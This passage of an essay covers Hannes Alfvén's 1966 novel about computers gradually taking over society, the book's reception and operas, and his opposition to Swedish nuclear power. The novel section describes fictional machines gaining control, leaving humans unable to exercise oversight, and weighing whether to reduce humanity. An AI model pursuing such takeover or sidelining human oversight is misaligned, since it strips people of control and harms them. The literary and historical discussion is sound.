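The other explanations blame people. In one, the experts in reorganisation had abolished every profession except programming, maintenance and their own, so they had only each other left to abolish. Rival groups may then have fought for the central computers in a battle of signals that lasted less than a second. According to another theory, society stops once everyone is a bureaucrat. This theory relies on Parkinson's Law, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson's satirical observation that bureaucracies grow however little work they have.

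The narrator then refers to "the bureaucratic disaster" as if its cause were settled. The survivors rebuild, get the computers running again and decide to keep humans out of every vital function. They base this decision on a theory that the narrator has just called unproved, although two of the possible causes were faults in a network that computers already ran. This is the weakest step in the narrator's argument, and Alfvén probably left it easy to see on purpose.

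First the computers take over their own maintenance. They still depend on engineers to build them, and engineers might panic or go on strike. The solution is the supercomputer, about a hundred advanced machines linked together, which can build others like itself from materials that the machines mine. The narrator is sure that computers have no lust for power, because they have never needed anything except electricity and maintenance, although by now they control both of these and everything else.

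At the end of the book, people live in great comfort, "like parasites on the data machines", while supercomputers calculate whether to keep them. One reason to keep them is tradition, since people kept some horses after they had engines. Humans might also be useful as insurance, because they restarted the computers after the last disaster. The reasons against are the small risk of sabotage and the cost of feeding so many idle people. The narrator expects the computers to at least reduce the number of humans, says the decision may come within microseconds, and ends the book with the line "We shall all live happily ever after."

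### Who is "we"?

Triple Canopy takes the ending as proof that the narrator is a computer. SF Encyclopedia says the narrator might be human, and Schlock Value's reviewer had trouble deciding. The text supports the doubt, since the narrator writes "our society" and wonders whether it can afford mankind, but also refers to computers as "they" and to sights that "all of us" have seen as tourists.

Alfvén probably thought of the narrator, Olof Johannesson, as a machine and chose not to say so. The best evidence is a libretto he and Inger later outlined for an opera based on the book, in which Johannesson is a synthetic computer voice. If the narrator is human, the ending is bleaker, because a person whose own upkeep is under review looks forward to the result "with complete confidence".

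### Is it a warning?

KTH's *Exhibition*, a notice for a library display in 2022, describes the novel as satirical. Many of Alfvén's targets are Swedish. Swedish reformers had recently replaced the country's older schools with a "unity school" and then a "basic school", and Alfvén adds a "nullity school", where pupils don't have to learn anything. He mocks courts and the police just as harshly. In the novel, crime falls in every category, but the number of categories rises so fast that total crime goes up.

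The jokes are mostly about human incompetence, so they also strengthen the case for computers. The machines end war and hunger, and they translate so well that minority languages survive. SF Encyclopedia reads the book as an argument that humans are an intermediate step in the evolution of machines, an idea it calls chilling. In the Triple Canopy essay, the artist Anna Lundh says Alfvén is neither for nor against technology and that his book is either both utopian and dystopian or neither.

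The novel still contains a definite warning about safeguards that nobody can use. A convicted person may appeal by finding one error in the computer's record of the trial, which runs to miles of punched tape. A citizen may vote against Proposal No. 1, and a manager may overrule the machine. Ministers were free to reject the wiring diagram. The computers never take these rights away, but people lose them in practice because they no longer know enough to use them, and each step towards that point saved somebody trouble.

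Alfvén does not show where people should have stopped delegating work to machines, or give a rule for deciding. Almost every step in the book is sensible at the time. People could have kept their independence only by doing tedious work that machines do better, and no one in the book argues for that.

Few of his comments on computers are recorded. On 14 September 1967 he held a press conference with the composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl, who was planning the opera. According to Triple Canopy, the two talked unsentimentally about how computers would relieve people of chores and eventually of thinking. This is weak evidence for what Alfvén believed, because the account does not separate his words from Blomdahl's and both men were there to publicise a production. But neither seems to have sounded alarmed, and Blomdahl said that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer".

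Alfvén did not mention computers in his Nobel lecture three years later, although physicists and mathematicians were by then starting to hold international conferences about them. This may suggest that he did not think computers were about to replace humanity, but the evidence is weak because the lecture was about plasmas and the origin of the planets.

Schlock Value repeats Wikipedia's statement that Alfvén had a "long-standing distrust of computers", but points out that it has no citation. The claim fits poorly with his scientific work. UCSD's list of his papers includes a 1970 piece called "Apokatastasis, or Rewinding the Solar System--at IBM Speed", and in 1986 he praised Peratt's plasma simulations. He seems to have been quite happy with computers as tools for calculation, and the novel is about what happens when they become more than that.

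### Reviews and translations

The book sold well in Sweden. It started a debate among politicians and intellectuals about the future of computing, according to a crowdfunding proposal for a new edition (Manifund, 2024). In the early 1970s that debate gave way to one about data and privacy.

Naomi Walford's English translation came out in 1968, published in London by Gollancz as *The Great Computer* and in New York by Coward-McCann as *The Tale of the Big Computer*, which ran to 126 pages. In 1969 Award Books issued a paperback called *The End of Man?* Its back cover advertised a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the machine, but the novel contains no such battle. The narrator mentions revolt only to explain that it would be foolish, since the computers control production and would stop it.

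One critic called the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation", which is accurate and presumably what Alfvén intended. Harvey Gardner reviewed the novel for the *New York Times* in 1968 without knowing who Olof Johannesson was. Werner Wiskari, who had reported on the opera for the same newspaper, wrote in to correct him.

A German translation appeared in 1970. In 1973 the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used it to start a public discussion in Germany about the future role of computers. Brunnstein later strongly influenced German privacy and computer security law, though it is unclear how much of this was due to Alfvén.

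### Blomdahl's unfinished opera

Blomdahl was well suited to set the novel to music. In 1959 he had great success with *Aniara*, an opera set on a spaceship and based on a poem by Harry Martinson. He was in a Stockholm hospital after a heart attack when Alfvén's book came out, and a friend brought him a copy, according to KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022). Alfvén first refused Blomdahl's proposal because he thought the book was too abstract, but later agreed on condition that he could write the libretto with Inger.

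The Royal Opera in Stockholm commissioned the work in 1967 for the 1969–70 season, and the Metropolitan Opera in New York invited it for an American premiere. There was no music to present at the press conference, which Blomdahl insisted on holding in Alfvén's department, but there were many plans. Blomdahl wanted no arias and no central character. A choir would sing scientific and technical phrases, and the only soloist would be the computer voice, which the speech researcher Gunnar Fant was to synthesise at KTH. Recordings of heartbeats from cardiac patients, including Blomdahl, would represent the stress of modern life. Cosmic radiation would partly control the tape recorders, so that every performance would sound different.

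Blomdahl spent months collecting material while he waited for a new electronic music studio. In the summer of 1968 he telephoned Alfvén to say he was ready to start composing, and that evening he had a second, fatal heart attack. Triple Canopy gives the date as Friday, 14 July 1968, but that day was a Sunday. The right month is almost certainly June, when the 14th was a Friday. Blomdahl left a few experimental recordings, including some of crystal glasses. The libretto never got beyond an outline, and the project ended with his death.

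### The opera of 2022

KTH staged an opera of the novel in 2022 with the Vadstena Academy, a Swedish opera foundation. KTH had planned the production for December 2020, fifty years after Alfvén's Nobel Prize, but the pandemic delayed it. Åsa and Carl Unander-Scharin, a choreographer and a composer, wrote a new libretto and new music under the title *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine*. Although Alfvén had campaigned against nuclear power, the opera opened on 1 December in the hall of a former nuclear reactor, 25 metres underground according to KTH's *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine*.

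The cast included four singers, a dancer and a recorded voice from the future. Singers made their own accompaniment by pulling and leaning on the cords of an electronic instrument, and performers could use rings on their fingers to play an old cinema organ from a distance. Carl Unander-Scharin read the story as a question about artificial intelligence: "where could we be heading if we don't think this through?" His question is closer to a plain warning than anything Alfvén is known to have said about the book.

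### A historian's case for the book

KTH also calls the novel a cult classic in Silicon Valley, but offers no evidence, and the same article places Alfvén's Californian post at Berkeley instead of San Diego. According to the more believable account in the Manifund proposal, readers outside Sweden have largely forgotten the book, and no publisher has reissued it in English for more than half a century. Swedish publishers have reissued it several times, most recently in an illustrated fiftieth-anniversary edition in 2016.

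Johan Fredrikzon, a historian of artificial intelligence at KTH, almost certainly wrote the proposal. His KTH staff profile, *Johan Fredrikzon*, matches the author's degrees and stay at Stanford, and a KTH publication list includes a 2013 item by him with the novel's title. He sought 20,000 dollars towards a new English edition and reported that Stanford University Press had expressed interest.

Fredrikzon values the novel as the earliest story he knows of in which superintelligent machines endanger humanity through a breakdown of government. He calls the machines "Misaligned – not evil", meaning that their goals differ from ours but they don't hate us. People hand over control because the computers are more capable, and then nobody needs people any more. He contrasts this with the robot uprising in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and names Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) as an earlier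 work about machines that reproduce.

This fits the plot well, with one reservation. Fredrikzon is right that the humans do not have to be exterminated, but the supercomputers are considering something close to it, in order to save money. The narrator defends thrift as a moral duty of rich societies, a principle the computers inherited from humans but no longer apply for humans' benefit.

He also sees in the book a slow version of the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's idea from the early 1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on. This match is looser, because Alfvén's supercomputers build more of their own kind, which the narrator compares to the origin of life, but the narrator never describes a machine designing its own superior. The narrator does expect "even swifter evolution" in the age to come, but by then people have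 lost control, most of it to machines that the narrator rates below a human brain.

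## Why did he leave Sweden and turn against nuclear power?

In the early 1960s Alfvén sat on the board of AB Atomenergi, the company that ran Sweden's nuclear programme, and he thought it was building the wrong kind of reactor. His first quarrel with the programme was about engineering and money. He seems to have turned against nuclear power itself only around 1970, after taking a post in California.

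### The Swedish line

The Swedish state founded AB Atomenergi in 1947, with local authorities and private companies as part-owners. The Second World War had cut off Sweden's imports, and the government wanted energy that did not depend on foreign suppliers. Swedish shale contains a lot of uranium in low concentrations. Engineers planned reactors that could run on this uranium without enrichment, a plan known as "the Swedish line".

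Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits easily when a slow neutron hits it. To keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a few per cent uranium-235. Sweden had no enrichment plant. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer and works with natural uranium.

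Heavy-water reactors also offered a route to a bomb. Most of their fuel is uranium-238, whose nuclei usually turn into plutonium-239 within days of capturing a neutron. Chemists can then separate the plutonium from the fuel. According to *The Swedish line*, a history from the state power company Vattenfall, the programme had both industrial and military aims, and very few people knew of the bomb plans.

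Per Högselius, a historian of technology at KTH, told the magazine Universitetsläraren that the idea of a Swedish bomb essentially ended in the mid-1950s. That seems early, because Swedish politicians were still arguing about a bomb at the end of the decade, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968.

### Marviken

The first power reactor of the Swedish line, at Ågesta, began heating a Stockholm suburb in 1964. It cost about 175 million kronor, five times the estimate. Parliament had already approved a larger reactor at Marviken, on the Baltic coast near Alfvén's home town of Norrköping.

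The Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 194 år 1970* (1970), the bill that ended the Marviken project, describes how the design grew more ambitious. The first version, from 1962, was a 105-megawatt reactor much like Ågesta. A year later the planners decided to let the water boil inside the reactor and superheat the steam there, heating it well past boiling point to get more power from the turbine. They hoped for 200 megawatts.

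But superheating required enriched uranium from abroad. In a conservative motion demanding an inquiry, *Motion i Andra kammaren, nr 1598 år 1970*, Kristensson (1970) pointed out that choosing superheating had in effect already meant abandoning the Swedish line.

Construction of Marviken began in 1965. By August 1969 AB Atomenergi had given up superheating, and engineers then found that the core was less stable than the designers had assumed. Vattenfall warned that the reactor might never be fit to run. In May 1970, after the project had cost about 480 million kronor, the government let the company stop work. Marviken, which Högselius calls "one of the absolute worst failures in Swedish industrial history", never ran as a nuclear power station, and Vattenfall converted it to burn oil.

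Ståhl and Ohlin (1968), in *Motion i Andra kammaren, nr 1307 år 1968*, wrote that Alfvén firmly urged the company very early in the work to switch Marviken to another technology. They were Liberal politicians attacking the government, so they had a motive to cite a famous critic, but Kristensson also reports that Alfvén criticised the project as a board member and that the company rejected his criticism.

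Kristensson describes the dispute as one about cost. The critics doubted that small heavy-water reactors could be affordable, and later doubted that large ones could compete with American light-water reactors. Neither motion suggests that Alfvén wanted Sweden to do without reactors.

AB Atomenergi and Vattenfall asked the government to end work on Marviken three years after Alfvén had gone to California. Birgitta Hambraeus, a Centre Party member of Parliament who became his main political ally, writes in her memoir, *Att göra uppror i riksdagen*, that he stopped the project for safety reasons, which gives him more credit than the records support. But events proved him right about the technology, as Vattenfall chose a light-water reactor for its own first nuclear plant in 1968.

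### The departure of 1967

Peratt's *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta* says that Alfvén left Sweden because its nuclear research programme gave too little money to peaceful fusion research. In this account, he publicly denounced the programme for this and announced, "My work is no longer desired in this country." Peratt took the quotation from a 1970 article, published three years after Alfvén left.

In other accounts, he left because of his attacks on the government's energy policy. The two explanations probably describe the same quarrel. According to Ståhl and Ohlin, the state had spent about 2 billion kronor on nuclear energy, while the research councils for science and technology long received a few tens of millions at most. Many prominent scientists thought the money was badly divided. A plasma physicist who wanted funds for fusion had good reason to resent a reactor he had advised against.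 This is an inference, though, because the motions don't mention fusion and Peratt doesn't mention Marviken.

Secrecy made the quarrel worse. AB Atomenergi forbade its staff to discuss its work and told Parliament little. Kristensson reports that the company also silenced a group of its engineers who had criticised Marviken in a memorandum.

After Alfvén announced that he was leaving Sweden, he received offers of professorships from the Soviet Union and the United States. He spent two months in the Soviet Union, tried the University of Southern California and then settled at UCSD. He did not leave Sweden completely, since he kept his Stockholm chair, and in 1970 the Nobel Foundation's *Hannes Alfvén* still described him as a visiting professor in San Diego.

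Peratt says that Alfvén and the Swedish government eventually reconciled, but gives no date. The reconciliation can't have been complete by 1972, when Hambraeus read in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that Prime Minister Olof Palme had refused to let Alfvén speak about nuclear power at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm.

### The case against fission

According to Fälthammar's obituary on MacTutor, Alfvén had supported peaceful nuclear energy but became a "vigorous opponent" when he realised its problems and its connections with nuclear arms. He had completely changed his position by 1972, when he published "Energy and Environment" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

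Beyond Nuclear's *Nobel Laureate, Hannes Alfven of Sweden, 1972* reproduces a passage from that year that lists what fission needs to be safe. Critical devices must work, and people in key positions must follow all their instructions. Nobody may sabotage a plant or hijack a shipment. No reactor, reprocessing plant or waste store anywhere may be in a region of riots, guerrilla fighting or war. The list ends with "No Acts of God can be permitted."

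Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, accepted much of this. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering abundant energy in return for institutions that were unusually watchful and long-lasting. He thought the bargain was worth making. *The Faustian Bargain*, published in *Resources*, objected that even a few decades of fission would leave people a dangerous material to manage "essentially forever", and that cost-benefit analysis could not settle such an ethical question.

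In *Salvaging the Atomic Age*, Weinberg later described a more cautious way to build reactors, in large unpopulated zones ringed by villages of plant workers used to handling radioactivity. This could reduce human error and the number of people at risk, but it would do little to reduce the danger from war.

The physicist Hans Bethe disagreed with Alfvén more sharply. In "The Necessity of Fission Power" (*Scientific American*, 1976), he argued that other sources could not replace oil soon enough and that the risks of reactors were acceptably small. Alfvén continued the argument in "Comments on Dr. Bethe's Paper" (1977), which UCSD lists among his writings.

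Alfvén was right that things would go wrong. Since 1972 there have been major accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which works out to roughly one major accident per 7,000 reactor-years, or one about every 17 years with 400 reactors running. In 2022 Russian troops also seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, which is the kind of event he had warned about.

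Alfvén's conditions show that fission can't be perfectly safe, but the same is true of dams, and it doesn't follow that fission is worse than the alternatives. Sigvard Eklund, who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for twenty years, argued in *Före och efter Tjernobyl*, an article written after Chernobyl, that people must compare the effects of radiation with the damage from fossil fuels. He was hardly neutral, but the comparison is fair. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

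### Waste in cracked rock

Plutonium-239 loses half its atoms every 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent is left after 100,000 years. In the early 1970s Sweden had no settled plan for keeping it away from people for that long. Hambraeus recalls asking a professor who favoured nuclear power what to do with the waste. He suggested guarding it in a factory, but when she asked for how long, he said he had not thought about that.

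Swedish engineers later proposed burying the waste in granite, but Alfvén thought the rock was too cracked. Peratt remembers him driving visitors through the countryside and stopping to show them the cracks. Alfvén also annotated a 1974 paper by Nils Hast on stress in the Earth's crust.

The industry has since designed its repository assuming that the rock has cracks. SKB, the company responsible for Swedish nuclear waste, plans to put spent fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and bury them about 500 metres down at Forsmark, north of Stockholm. It chose Forsmark in 2009 largely because the rock there has few water-bearing fractures at that depth.

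The main scientific dispute then moved from the rock to the copper canisters. Researchers at KTH argued that these could corrode faster than SKB expected, and in 2018 a Swedish environmental court told the government that the evidence on them was not yet good enough. The government approved the repository in 2022 after SKB supplied more evidence, and SKB began construction in January 2025.

Alfvén's objection is weaker than it was, since a few visible cracks at the surface are poor evidence of the condition of rock half a kilometre down. But nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years, so the safety case still depends on models and evidence from old rocks and metals.

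### Bombs and fusion

The link with weapons mattered most to Alfvén. According to Hambraeus, he called nuclear power and nuclear weapons "Siamese twins" because people who master the technology can use it for either. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a bomb needs less than ten, although plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel is harder to use in a weapon.

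India's 1974 bomb test supported his argument, because the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sweden's own programme had combined civil and military aims from the start. But Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb and kept its reactors, and most of the thirty or so countries with nuclear power have never built a weapon. A civil programme makes a bomb easier to build, but a government still has to decide to build one.

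Alfvén treated fusion differently from fission. He had demanded more money for fusion in 1967, and he compared the two types of reactor in a 1971 memorandum. Fusion makes no plutonium unless someone puts uranium in the reactor, and it doesn't leave the kind of spent fuel that fission does, but its neutrons make the reactor's structure radioactive.

The IAEA's 1970s article *Nuclear Power, Safety and Environment* replied that fusion might not arrive until well into the next century and that fission was "the only alternative available now". The IAEA was right about fusion, which still runs no commercial power station, but too pessimistic about other sources. Wind and solar power together produced more of the world's electricity than nuclear power did in 2024, although they took half a century to reach that level.

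### Pugwash, California and the language of the bomb

Alfvén was president of Pugwash by 1971, when he gave its presidential address. Population growth was one of his main concerns there, and in 1973 he proposed a world energy institute. He and his wife Kerstin had written a popular book on such questions, published in Swedish in 1969 as *M-70* and in English in 1972 as *Living on the Third Planet*.

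In California he campaigned with Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had worked on the wartime bomb project. They wrote joint testimony on the state's 1976 nuclear initiative, which would have restricted reactors unless their owners accepted full liability for accidents and the legislature found their safety systems and waste disposal adequate. Voters rejected the initiative by about two to one. That year the legislature passed a milder law that blocks new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste. It is unclear whether the testimony affected either decision.

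By the 1980s Alfvén was writing more about weapons and the words people used for them. His papers in San Diego include "Annihilators and Omnicide" (1983–84), a "War-Peace Dictionary" (1985) and "Honest Language: Semantics of the Nuclear Debate" (1986). He called nuclear weapons "annihilators" because he thought they were too destructive to be called weapons. The philosopher John Somerville, one of his correspondents, had popularised the word "omnicide" for the killing of everyone.

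### How much did he change Swedish politics?

Alfvén's letters to Hambraeus from 1972–73 and to Thorbjörn Fälldin, the Centre Party's leader, from 1974–76 show only that he had access to both. The events of 1973 are better evidence.

The Centre Party had asked Hambraeus in 1971 to find out whether nuclear power was dangerous. She thought it was safe until she read in an OECD report that its waste must stay isolated "in perpetuity". After the *Aftonbladet* story she wrote to Alfvén, who invited her to breakfast and explained the risks. In January 1973 she proposed that Parliament stop the expansion if the dangers were as serious as she believed.

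A parliamentary committee questioned Alfvén and several researchers from Gothenburg about her proposal. Hambraeus used his visit to arrange a lunch with Fälldin, who was impressed. Parliament then decided not to approve any more reactors until it had new and broader evidence. The Laka Foundation, an anti-nuclear archive, calls this a moratorium, but the 11 reactors that Parliament had already approved could go ahead. The power industry had wanted at least 24.

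That June Alfvén spoke at the Centre Party's conference in Luleå, and the party came out against nuclear power. Hambraeus, his ally, credits him with persuading it, though she also says its environment group had been moving that way for some time. Vattenfall owned reactors and had no reason to flatter him, but its *Opposition to nuclear power* also places the turning point at the conference and singles out his speech. He probably sped up and hardened a change that had already begun.

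Alfvén cared most about nuclear power's link with weapons, but waste was the argument that moved voters. Hambraeus concentrated on waste because she doubted that the weapons link would persuade Swedes, who had already given up the bomb. A study in SKB's *Årsbok 2010* examines how waste became the main issue of the 1976 election. Fälldin became prime minister and ended 44 years of Social Democratic government, although his own party's share of the vote fell slightly.

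The morning after the election, Alfvén walked over to congratulate Fälldin, who had spent the night in a house nearby. Hambraeus thinks Alfvén hoped for a role in the new government. He got none, and as far as she knows nobody in the government contacted him again.

The new government then required reactor owners to show, before loading a new reactor, how they would deal with spent fuel. A reprocessing contract could meet part of this requirement. Reprocessing separates plutonium, so the rule encouraged the technology that worried Alfvén most.

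Fälldin's coalition broke up over nuclear power in 1978. After a referendum in 1980, Parliament allowed twelve reactors but promised to close them by 2010. It dropped that deadline in 1997, and in 2016 the Centre Party itself joined an agreement that let companies replace old reactors. In 2025 Parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones, and Vattenfall shortlisted two suppliers of small reactors for its Ringhals site on the west coast.
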